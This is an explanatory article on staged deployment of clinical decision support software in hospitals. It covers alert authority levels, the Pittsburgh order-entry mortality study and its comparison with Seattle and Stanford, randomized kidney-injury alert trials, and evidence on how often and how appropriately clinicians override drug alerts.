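# Staged deployment of AI in high-stakes institutions: what hospitals learned from clinical decision support

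## What is clinical decision support, and what does it mean to deploy it in stages?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians warnings, reminders, predictions or advice about a particular patient. Researchers built the first such systems more than 40 years ago, and by 2017 more than 90% of US hospitals had some form of it in their record systems, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Its most familiar use is catching prescribing errors. Deploying CDS in stages means starting with tight limits on who uses it and what it may do, and loosening them only when the results so far justify it.

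### One order, one alert

Suppose a hospital doctor wants to treat a urinary infection with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The patient already takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, so the combination can cause serious bleeding.

The doctor opens the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the software in which the hospital keeps its records and through which most clinical work passes. The doctor enters the order through computerized provider order entry (CPOE), the part of the EHR where clinicians order drugs, tests and procedures, and it goes straight to the pharmacy. With a paper order, someone would have had to read the doctor's handwriting and copy it out. A companion primer, PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), cites a classic study of hospital inpatients in which about 90% of medication errors arose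 during ordering or transcribing, before the pharmacist dispensed anything. Legible, complete orders remove some of those errors, but they don't help a doctor who has forgotten about the warfarin.

Decision support is meant for that doctor. The software compares the new drug with the patient's medication list, finds the pair in a table of known interactions and shows an alert. The doctor can accept the alert and pick another antibiotic, or override it and carry on. Overriding may well be right, for example if no other antibiotic will work and the doctor plans to test the patient's clotting every day. An override counts as appropriate if reviewers who look at the case afterwards agree with it. The override rate (overridden alerts divided by all alerts shown) is high in most places where researchers have measured it. One suspected reason is alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond properly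 less often because too many alerts appear or too few are useful.

### Rules, predictions and generated text

The warfarin alert comes from a rule that a person wrote, and a pharmacist can read that rule and judge whether it is correct. When such an alert annoys people, it is usually because the alert is correct but irrelevant, as when the clinic already monitors the patient's clotting.

Predictive models use statistical analysis or machine learning to classify people or give them a risk score. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office for health records technology, calls this "predictive AI". A typical model uses vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the chance that an inpatient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers fit the model to past patients' records, and the hospital then chooses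 the score at which an alert fires. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, which reduces the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. Performance can also drift, which means it changes because the patients, clinical practice or data have changed while the software has stayed the same.

Generative tools produce new content, usually text. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives as examples draft messages, suggested billing codes and "ambient scribes", which turn a recorded conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. A bad note has no score that a hospital could adjust. The error is a wrong sentence among correct ones, and AHRQ, in guidance on AI in diagnosis, warns hospitals about output that looks plausible but is clinically inappropriate.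 A scribe is not strictly decision support, because it gives no advice, but the next clinician to treat the patient will read the note and base decisions on it.

### Reach and authority

A deployment can grow in two directions. One is reach: a single ward, then a hospital, then many hospitals. The other is authority, meaning how far the software may intervene in the work. For the warfarin patient, authority could rise like this:

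| Authority | What happens when the doctor orders the antibiotic |
| --- | --- |
| Silent | The software logs a warning that only an evaluation team can see |
| Visible on request | A small mark appears beside the order, and the doctor may open it or ignore it |
| Interrupting | A window covers the order until the doctor accepts or overrides the alert |
| Blocking | The order cannot go through while warfarin is on the medication list |
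| Acting alone | The software swaps the antibiotic or orders a clotting test, and nobody confirms it |

In a silent trial, the lowest level, the model runs on live data but the people treating the patients see none of its output. A hard stop is an alert that blocks the order. It can prevent an error that an interrupting alert would let through, but it also gives busy people a reason to find a workaround. For instance, a doctor might telephone the order to the pharmacy to avoid the procedure the software was meant to enforce.

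The clinician's job also changes as the software gains authority. AHRQ describes a shift from making decisions to supervising automated ones, and compares it with the arrival of autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when pilots missed warnings, trusted the equipment too much and lost manual skills. Researchers call this excessive trust automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This bias matters little while a model runs silently. Once a model acts alone, its mistakes reach the patient unless some other safeguard catches them.

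A system can advance in one of these directions without advancing in the other. Bakker and colleagues tested drug-interaction alerts in Dutch intensive care with a stepped-wedge trial, in which sites change over one after another in random order so that researchers can compare those that have changed with those still waiting. Reach grew at each step, but the type of alert stayed the same, interrupting clinicians throughout. The reverse happens when one ward turns an interrupting alert into a hard stop without extending the software to other wards.

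Knowing that a hospital is piloting a tool on one ward isn't enough to judge how cautious the deployment is, because the risk also depends on what the tool can do. A tool that blocks orders on one ward may put more patients at risk than one that displays an optional score in fifty hospitals.

### Stages, gates and the single switch

A stage is a period of deployment with fixed limits on who uses the system (its reach) and what it may do (its authority). A gate is the decision at the end of a stage, based on stated criteria, to advance, stay, go back or stop.

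A hospital might run the sepsis model silently on one ward for two months, then show the score to that ward's nurses, then let the model page them. Before the first gate, the hospital would write down its criteria for moving on, such as a minimum PPV and a maximum number of pages per nurse per shift. If the model doesn't meet them, the hospital keeps it silent or drops it. A rollout plan with dates but no criteria has no gates in this sense, and neither does a pilot that everyone knows will end in expansion.

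The alternative is to switch a whole institution over at a single go-live, the moment a site starts to use a new system in real care. The main argument against doing so, and for staging, is that new software has faults that testing did not find. It is better to meet them with twenty patients than with two thousand, while the old way of working is still at hand and there are wards without the software to compare against. (Staging has a price too. If the alert works, patients on the waiting wards go without it.)

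The main argument for switching all at once is that running old and new systems side by side is itself hazardous. When a patient moves from an emergency department that orders on paper to a ward that orders by computer, somebody has to copy the orders across and may leave out a drug or enter it twice. PSNet lists the persistence of paper orders among the unintended consequences of computerized order entry. It also mentions early installations that failed so badly that hospitals abandoned them.

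This argument is strong when a hospital is introducing the record system itself, because wards, pharmacy and laboratory all have to share the same orders. It is much weaker for a model added to a record that everyone already uses, because a ward with the sepsis model can work next to a ward without it and nobody has to copy anything. It has almost no force against staging authority, because a hospital could turn on order entry everywhere in one night and still keep most of its alerts silent for the first month.

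### How the software spread

In the 1990s and 2000s, the systems that researchers wrote about were mostly built by a few leading hospitals, which wrote their own record software, tested alerts on their own doctors and revised the alerts. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review of the evidence, mentions a trial from this period in which medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%. Most hospitals had no such system. In 2008 only 9% of US acute care hospitals outside the federal government had even a basic electronic health record (EHR), according to ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). The HITECH Act of 2009 then offered hospitals and clinics money to adopt certified systems. The share of hospitals with a basic EHR reached 44% in 2012, 76% in 2014 and 98% in 2018,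 and by 2024 more than 99% had a certified one. ONC ended its formal reporting of the figure with *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024*, because nearly every hospital now had an EHR.

To receive the subsidy in the program's second phase, hospitals had to turn on checks for drug interactions and drug allergies and keep them on for the whole reporting period. Hospitals that had never designed an alert bought them. AHRQ notes that today's decision support comes largely from vendors and fits local conditions less closely than home-grown systems did. The impressive early results came from institutions that could tune their own alerts, so those results need to be discounted somewhat.

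According to ONC, the share of hospitals with predictive AI built into the EHR rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Adoption seems to depend heavily on the EHR vendor. In 2024, 90% of hospitals using the market leader's EHR had predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports 69% for 2025. The two sources count differently, so the lower figure doesn't indicate a decline. ONC left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 figure treats them as non-users and also includes models that run outside the EHR.

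Hospitals adopted generative AI faster. Everson and colleagues found it built into the EHR at 31.5% of hospitals in 2024 and expected about half to use it by the end of 2025. In the 2025 survey, the figure was 61%, or 77% counting tools outside the EHR. Ambient documentation was the most common use, at 73% of hospitals, and Richwine and colleagues think the quick uptake is probably related to a perception that administrative uses carry less risk.

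These figures all measure how widely AI is used. The survey form has boxes for the kinds of AI a hospital uses and the tasks it uses them for, but none for how much authority the AI has. A hospital that displays a sepsis score in a side column nobody reads would tick the same box as one whose model sends interruptive alerts to every nurse on the floor.

### Whether the alerts help

Prescribing alerts generally improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, covered 69 studies and found a benefit for prescribing in 58 (84%).

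The better-designed studies found a benefit less often. Eight of the 13 randomized trials did, compared with 50 of the 56 studies that followed prescribing over time without randomizing anyone. Without randomization, a change that was coming anyway can look like an effect of the alert, and only 12 of the 56 studies allowed for seasonal differences. Studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished. Still, most of the randomized trials found a benefit from software that many clinicians consider a nuisance.

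The type of alert also makes a difference, though there are few studies of each type. Allergy alerts improved prescribing in all four studies where their effect could be judged separately, and alerts based on laboratory results did so in 9 of 11. Drug-interaction alerts, such as those for warfarin, improved prescribing in 5 of 10.

It is less clear whether patients end up better off, because most of the studies measured only prescribing. Eleven also measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care. AHRQ reached a similar view from a different set of studies. It found moderately strong evidence that order entry with decision support reduces medication errors, and weak evidence that it reduces drug-related injuries.

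One of the eleven was a randomized trial of a nearly hard-stop alert for the pair in the example, warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The alert reduced prescribing of the dangerous combination, so *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* lists the trial among those with a benefit for prescribing. But the alert also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, and the investigators ended the trial early. Few studies record both benefits and harms. The evidence for each mostly comes from separate studies in different settings, which is why AHRQ considers the net benefit difficult to estimate.

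## Why did order-entry software go with more deaths in one hospital and not in others?

Few studies of order entry have counted deaths. The best known comes from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which switched on a commercial order-entry system throughout the hospital over six days in October 2002.

*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) looked back at 1,942 children whom other hospitals had sent to Pittsburgh for specialized care. In the 13 months before the hospital introduced order-entry software, 39 of 1,394 children died, or 2.80%. In the five months after, 36 of 548 died, or 6.57%, compared with about 15 deaths expected at the earlier rate. After the researchers adjusted for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The ratio was about 2.4 before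 adjustment and rose after it, so the children being sicker, as far as the researchers could measure, doesn't explain the increase in deaths.

The researchers had expected deaths to fall. The hospital had bought the system to prevent errors, and The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) mentions another study from the same hospital that found fewer drug injuries after it introduced order entry. Both results could be true, because an extra check may protect many patients from a wrong dose while dangerously delaying treatment for a few.

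### What changed for a child on the way to Pittsburgh

Under the old system, doctors could write orders for a child who was still on the way to the hospital. The new system accepted orders only after the child had arrived and been registered, so the first drugs could no longer be ready when the child arrived.

Entering an order also took longer. In Relias Media's *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality*, Joseph Carcillo, a critical care doctor and co-author of the study, said that a handwritten order took seconds, but an electronic order for a child arriving in intensive care might take 10 to 20 clicks. If the child then got worse and the doctor wanted to add a drug, he said, the system could be locked because a pharmacist was working in it.

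A nurse then had to activate the order, and the pharmacy had to review and process it. Before the change, a nurse could take drugs from a dispensing cabinet and prepare them right away, without waiting for the order to go through the system. The hospital had also moved dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, and the computers sometimes froze. Working at their screens left doctors and nurses less time to watch the child or talk to each other.

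Most of these delays would matter little to a child on a general ward who is due a routine antibiotic. Carcillo guessed that the system worked fine for patients like that, but doubted that it could work for children who need many drugs quickly. If Pittsburgh had started on its general wards, the results there would not have shown whether the system would work in intensive care.

Order entry was only one of five changes that the hospital made together, according to a letter to the journal by Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*. The hospital also banned orders before arrival, moved to the central pharmacy, put more distance between doctors and nurses while orders were being written, and gave staff across the hospital new roles. Some of these changes came with the product, but a hospital could have kept paper orders for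 children in transit. Gesteland, Nebeker and Gardner (2006), in *These Are the Technologies That Try Men's Souls*, criticize the hospital for installing the software as it came, without order sets (ready-made groups of orders for common situations) or a module for pediatric intensive care. Morgan (2007), in *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?*, was surprised that clinicians were trained three months before the software went live.

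### What a before-and-after comparison can miss

Han and colleagues acknowledged that their study design could not establish cause and effect. Season alone might have produced a difference in deaths, because the five months after the software went live ran from October to March, while the 13 months before included a summer. When they compared matching five-month periods, the software was still associated with more deaths.

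The mechanisms are harder to check. Gesteland and colleagues point out that the study contains no measurements of the delays or the altered work, so the explanation rests on a plausible account from people who were there.

Selection is also a problem, because many hospitals were installing order entry, and one with an alarming run of deaths had more reason than the rest to investigate and publish. Christopher Longhurst, who later led the introduction of order entry at Stanford's children's hospital, says in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that the whole rise in Pittsburgh came from the first three months. The same article reports that the hospital reversed it. Staff struggling with a new system and then learning to use it would produce a short rise, but so would a chance cluster of deaths. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise this large, so a real but temporary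 harm seems more likely. Nobody can tell from these data how much of it came from the software and how much from the six days.

### Seattle and Stanford

Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same product about a year later, after its leaders had discussed the problems with their counterparts in Pittsburgh. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) reports that the death rate in the hospital's pediatric intensive care unit fell from 4.22% in the 13 months before installation to 3.46% in the 13 months after. Among the 284 children transferred from other hospitals, it fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. Neither fall was statistically significant. The death rate did not rise in the first five months either.

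The unit had roughly 100 deaths over the whole period, enough that a doubling would very probably have been visible. Only about 20 of those deaths were among transferred children, who most resemble Pittsburgh's patients, so a comparison limited to them is much less secure.

Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford installed order-entry software in 2007, using the same vendor as Pittsburgh, Cerner. Friedman (2010), writing for Stanford, reports that Longhurst and his team found a 20% fall in deaths across the hospital over 18 months, or about 36 fewer deaths. The team compared actual deaths with the number expected from the records of 42 similar hospitals, which is better than only counting deaths before and after.

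| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go-live | October 2002 | 2003 | Autumn 2007 |
| Patients studied | 1,942 children transferred in | 2,533 intensive care admissions | Nearly 100,000 discharges |
| Deaths | Rose from 2.80% to 6.57% | 4.22% before, 3.46% after (not significant) | Fell by 20% after adjustment |
| Preparation | Software installed without customization, over six days | Studied Pittsburgh's problems; built order sets; kept an emergency route for drugs | More than 18 months of work; extensive customization; mortality reported to the board |

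Seattle's changes directly addressed the problems in Pittsburgh. Del Beccaro and colleagues describe standardized order sets to shorten order entry, a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and an emphasis on doctors and nurses talking face to face. Stanford's project began in January 2006, a month after the Pittsburgh paper came out. Longhurst's team customized the software heavily and sent published research to staff every month. The hospital's board received 32 measures, including how long urgent orders took, how many orders doctors still gave by word of mouth, and mortality, which was added because of what had happened in Pittsburgh.

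### Was it the preparation?

The hospital that prepared least had the worst result, and the one that prepared longest had the best. But the three also differed in their patients, their staff and the year they began, and three hospitals are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of preparation. Longhurst mentions other changes at Stanford, involving intensive care staffing, rapid response teams (staff who come to the bedside when a patient deteriorates) and a training program for new nurses, any of which could reduce deaths.

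Selection also affects the favorable results. Longhurst recalls that his team decided to write up its results once it had 18 months of data showing a fall in mortality. Hospitals that saw no change have less to report, though some did publish. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system*, a before-and-after study of critically ill patients older than 12, found no significant change in mortality within 12 months. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* had the same result in an emergency department.

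The best argument that preparation explains the difference is that it may have prevented delays in care. After Stanford's system went live, urgent drugs, scans and laboratory tests all reached patients significantly faster, while drug injuries, already rare, didn't change significantly. If order entry saved lives there, faster care is a more likely reason than fewer errors. Pittsburgh's doctors blamed delays, and most of Seattle's precautions were meant to avoid them. The three accounts are consistent, although nobody in Pittsburgh timed the orders.

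Preparation is therefore a likely explanation, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it was the cause. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) collected comments from seven specialists, who judged the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable" because their design and implementation differed. Two Dutch hospitals offer a closer comparison, although the outcome was project success, not patient deaths. Aarts and Berg, whose abstract appears in OHSU's *CPOE Bibliography* (2019), studied an academic center and a large regional hospital that used the same order-entry system, running on the same computer. The system failed at the academic center and succeeded at the regional hospital.

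Longhurst concludes that "it's not the software, it's how you implement it". The evidence supports him about the software, since the same product can be associated with very different results in different hospitals. It supports him less about implementation, because hospitals also differ in many other ways.

### The kidney-alert trial

A randomized trial removes most of these difficulties because it compares patients with and without the software in the same hospitals at the same time. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports such a trial in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System, four of them teaching hospitals. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, occurs in about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms, and fewer than half of cases appear in the record.

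The software looked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. When a clinician opened a qualifying patient's chart, the EHR randomly assigned the patient to one of two groups. In the alert group, anyone authorized to write orders saw a window with a warning that the patient had a kidney injury. The window had an option to add the diagnosis to the record and a link to a set of low-risk tests, but it recommended no treatment specific to the patient. In the usual-care group, the software logged its alerts without showing them. The ethics boards waived consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

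The trial enrolled 6,030 patients over 22 months and found that the alerts did not improve patients' outcomes. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, gone on dialysis or progressed to a worse stage of kidney injury. Clinicians did respond to the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.8% in the usual-care group, and recorded the diagnosis more often.

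Deaths taken alone were also equal overall, but not within each type of hospital:

| Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six | 6,030 | 8.9% | 8.9% | About 1.0 |
| Four teaching | 5,265 | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching | 765 | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died with alerts and 33 without.

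This result calls for caution because the investigators chose to divide the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching after seeing the data. The protocol included a plan to look at each hospital separately, written before the alerts started at the hospitals where the harm later appeared, but it did not include this division. When results vary across six hospitals, it is often possible to find some trait that separates the good from the bad. Both non-teaching hospitals were also suburban, and they may have shared other features that nobody recorded. The variation in deaths across the six hospitals was only on the border of statistical significance (P=0.05), and adjusting for patients' characteristics reduced the relative risk in the non-teaching pair from 1.82 to 1.58.

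Wilson and colleagues think chance is unlikely to explain the harm seen with the alerts. The alerts could have looked dangerous by comparison if the usual-care patients had simply been lucky, but the death rate for such patients in the same two hospitals two years before the trial was also 8.6%, the same as in the usual-care group. They still call the finding hypothesis-generating and think it is premature to blame the lack of teaching.

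The researchers also failed to find a mechanism. They tested whether extra fluids, drug exposure, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts on the screen accounted for the deaths, and none did. "We don't have one clear culprit to explain the bad outcomes," Wilson said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). One guess is that the alerts distracted clinicians from more important work or pushed them to act when waiting would have been better. Another is that large teaching hospitals have safeguards against such mistakes that smaller hospitals lack.

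An outside safety board reviewed the trial four times while it was running, but its analyses didn't separate the hospitals. The two affected hospitals had 13% of the patients, and the other four had a slightly lower death rate, so the totals would have given the board little reason to worry. A staged rollout can miss harm at individual hospitals in the same way if the decision to move to the next stage is based only on pooled results.

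### What later studies of kidney alerts found

The Yale group's next trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), tested an alert with more specific advice. It enrolled 5,060 patients in four hospitals who were taking drugs that might harm the kidneys. Clinicians stopped at least one such drug within a day for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% without. In the alert group, 23.1% of patients died, received dialysis or had worsening kidney injury, compared with 25.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance (P=0.09). The effect again varied between hospitals (P=0.03).

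This trial also shows how badly a before-and-after comparison can mislead. It ran during the COVID pandemic. Among comparable patients from before the trial, only 16.8% had died, needed dialysis or progressed. If researchers had switched the alert on for everyone and compared outcomes with those of the earlier patients, they would have seen bad outcomes rise by more than a third and might well have blamed the alert. But the randomized control group did even worse than the patients with alerts.

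*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger changes in behavior at a teaching hospital in Nanjing, where the system sent clinicians a message with general advice on treatment. Among 2,208 patients, 82.6% of those with alerts received new intravenous fluids, compared with 61.8% of the others, and use of anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys fell by about half. Kidney function and deaths didn't differ significantly. So the lack of benefit in Connecticut and Rhode Island can't be explained just by doctors ignoring the alert window.

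The warnings may have come too late, after the kidney injury had begun, but a small trial gives no support to the idea that better prediction would have been enough. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learning score to find patients at risk before injury and sent a kidney specialist to see half of them. Among 180 patients at one center, creatinine rose no less in those who had the early visit. Doctors were also less likely to follow the specialists' advice when it came early. The trial was too small to settle whether such visits affect deaths.

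*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 earlier studies covering 41,837 patients. The relative risk of death with alerts was 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03), and the analysis suggests that a reduction as large as 10% is unlikely. Alerts were associated with somewhat less progression of the injury and with more dialysis, although the certainty of the dialysis finding is very low.

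Seven of the 13 studies weren't randomized, and some of those had much more encouraging results. Tome, Ramalho and colleagues (2022) reported in *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* that deaths within 30 days fell from 36.7% to 30.5% after alerts began. Atia, Evison and colleagues (2023) also found fewer deaths in hospital in *Does acute kidney injury alerting improve patient outcomes?* Alerts may have worked better at those sites because they came with recommendations for care, but both studies compared earlier patients with later ones, so other changes over time could also explain the drop.

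The later work neither confirms nor refutes the excess deaths in non-teaching hospitals. Four of the six randomized studies in Chen and colleagues' review were single-center studies, so they can't show how an effect differs between hospitals.

### Carrying a result to the next site

If the Yale system had piloted its kidney alert only at the teaching hospital where the relative risk of death, dialysis or progression was 0.80 (0.62 to 1.04), the result would have looked promising. Managers might reasonably have extended the alert to the other five hospitals, including the two where deaths were nearly twice as high with the alert as without it.

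A larger pilot at the same hospital wouldn't have helped, because the effect at a new site is the average effect plus a difference specific to that site. Enrolling more patients at the pilot hospital makes the estimate for that hospital more precise, but only adding hospitals can show how much they differ. A health system planning to expand would therefore learn more from 300 patients at each of ten varied hospitals than from 3,000 at one. The same problem arises when the US veterans' health system extends a new record system from its first hospitals to the rest, or when a hospital buys a sepsis model fitted to other hospitals' patients.

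Hospitals seem to learn more from another hospital's problems than from its good results. Knowing what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh, the Seattle hospital could check whether its own doctors would be able to order drugs before a child arrived, and fix the problem if they couldn't. It would have learned much less if Pittsburgh had reported only that deaths were unchanged, because a success doesn't show which of a hospital's habits made it possible. Chen and colleagues recommend that each hospital set up its own kidney alert and treatment protocol, suited to its needs.

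Even if every site tests the software afresh, though, a small hospital can hope to notice only a very large rise in its own death rate, not a moderate one. Detecting an increase of a fifth, from 8.6% to 10.3%, would take about 4,500 patients in each group, and the two non-teaching hospitals enrolled 765 between them.

A hospital can measure delays in treatment much sooner than it can detect a change in deaths. For each urgent order, it can record the time between the doctor's decision and the first dose, then compare a week of those times after the software goes live with the week before. Pittsburgh might have discovered its problem this way within days. Harm from the kidney alerts would have been harder to detect, because none of the measures that Wilson and colleagues examined would have revealed it. For such alerts, the best protection is probably to leave some patients at each site without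 the alert, pool the deaths across many sites, and examine the results for each kind of hospital as well as the total.

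## How often are alerts overridden, and is fatigue the reason?

Clinicians override about four in five drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7%). Rates in the individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Only five of the 44 studies examined clinical outcomes.

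Override rates were about as high twenty years ago. Papers on medication alerts often quote a range of 49% to 96%, which *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* traces to a systematic review from 2006. In a more recent hospital study, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The same paper lists early studies with rates of 58%, 88% and 95%, and later ones with 91%, 94% and 96%.

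Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) call alert fatigue a widely accepted explanation for overrides, but their tests of it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* had mixed results. Some overriding has nothing to do with fatigue, because clinicians who judged every alert correctly would still override most of them.

### The override rate of a perfect doctor

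Suppose doctors enter 1,000 drug orders, of which 5% are dangerous. The software has a sensitivity of 80%, so it fires on 40 of the 50 dangerous orders. Its specificity is 90%, so it also fires on 10% of the safe orders, or 95 of 950. Only 40 of the 135 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 30%. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would accept 40 and override 95, an override rate of 70%.

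If only 1% of the orders are dangerous, the same software does much worse:

| | 5% of orders dangerous | 1% of orders dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous orders among 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 8 |
| False alerts | 95 | 99 |
| PPV | 30% | 7.5% |
| Override rate of a doctor who is always right | 70% | 93% |

Safe orders now outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate on safe orders produces far more false alerts than correct ones. To bring the perfect doctor's override rate down to 50%, the software could flag only 8 of the 990 safe orders, which would require a specificity above 99%.

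The override rate is also a poor measure of how well a doctor judges alerts. A doctor who accepted 8 of the 107 alerts at random would have the same 93% override rate as the perfect doctor, but would catch fewer than one of the eight dangerous orders on average. A doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would have a rate of 100%, only seven points higher.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) examined the most serious category of drug interaction alert at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. Doctors there have to type a reason and confirm it with a password to override one of these alerts, but they still overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in two years.

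Half of the alerts warned about combining two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Usually the doctor was replacing one with the other. The software flags interacting drugs ordered up to seven days apart, so it treats a switch as a combination. Hospital pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of this alert and found that the patient actually had both drugs on order in 88 (1.1%). The doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88 cases.

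So Leuven's doctors were right to dismiss this alert about 99 times in 100, but about 1 time in 100 they left a patient exposed to serious bleeding. Their override rate for anticoagulant alerts, about 92%, doesn't show either fact, or what doctors think of the software. In a survey, 88% of 173 doctors rated the interaction alerts at least moderately useful, and nearly half said that an alert had led them to change a prescription in the past three months. (Only about one in ten invited doctors replied, and they may have been more enthusiastic than the rest.) *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that most alerts improve prescribing. This is compatible with high override rates, because prescribing improves even if doctors accept only one alert in ten, as long as that one is correct.

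### What reviewers find in the charts

Someone has to read the patient's record to judge whether an override was right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides, and in many of them reviewers did this. Typically, a pharmacist or doctor compares each override with criteria that a group of clinicians drew up from guidelines and experience. For example, overriding a dose alert might count as appropriate if the patient has already tolerated that dose. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

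In three of these studies, each in a different setting, clinicians overrode most alerts. In outpatient care, they overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged a sample of 600 overrides. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, they overrode 73.3% of alerts for allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs over three years. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, they overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts in 2016 and 2017, and two pharmacists independently judged 2,448 of the overrides.

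| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides, outpatients | Appropriate overrides, inpatients | Appropriate overrides, intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 92% | 97% | 83% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | Not studied |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2% | 88% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26% | 14% |
| All types reviewed | 53% | About 60% | 82% |

Clinicians were nearly always right to override allergy alerts, partly because the software could not identify which ingredient of a combination pill had caused a reaction. In the intensive care study, acetaminophen, a common painkiller, set off 40% of the overridden alerts in which the drug exactly matched a recorded allergy. In nine out of ten of those cases, the recorded allergy was to a pill that combines acetaminophen with another ingredient, such as the opioid oxycodone.

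More surprisingly, overriding kidney alerts was almost always wrong in the teaching hospital but usually right in intensive care. Brigham and Women's had changed its software between the two studies. Staff had made the kidney alerts in its old home-grown system as specific as they could. In May 2015 it moved to a commercial record system, and the number of medication alerts rose about fivefold. Half of the kidney overrides in the intensive care study concerned potassium, magnesium and similar supplements, for which the old system had no alerts. Clinicians had more bad alerts to dismiss and had not necessarily become better at judging them, so a high share of appropriate overrides can be a bad sign.

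The results also depend on the reviewers' criteria. Within each study, reviewers agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.97 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). But this shows only that they applied the same criteria in the same way, and another hospital may choose different criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care practices over the same three years as the outpatient study in the table. Its reviewers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The corresponding figure in the table is 12%. Different samples and different alerts may explain some of that gap, but it is too wide to generalize from either figure to all interaction alerts.

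Findings on kidney alerts agree more, at least for outpatients. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) report in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* that clinicians overrode 78.2% of these alerts and that only 29.4% of the overrides reviewed were appropriate. For dose alerts, the share of appropriate overrides varies even within intensive care. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* describes a study in which almost 90% of overrides of maximum-dose alerts were appropriate, with insulin the most frequent drug. In the study of six units, only 44% of the dose overrides were appropriate, and most of those alerts concerned sedatives.

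### Harm after a mistaken override

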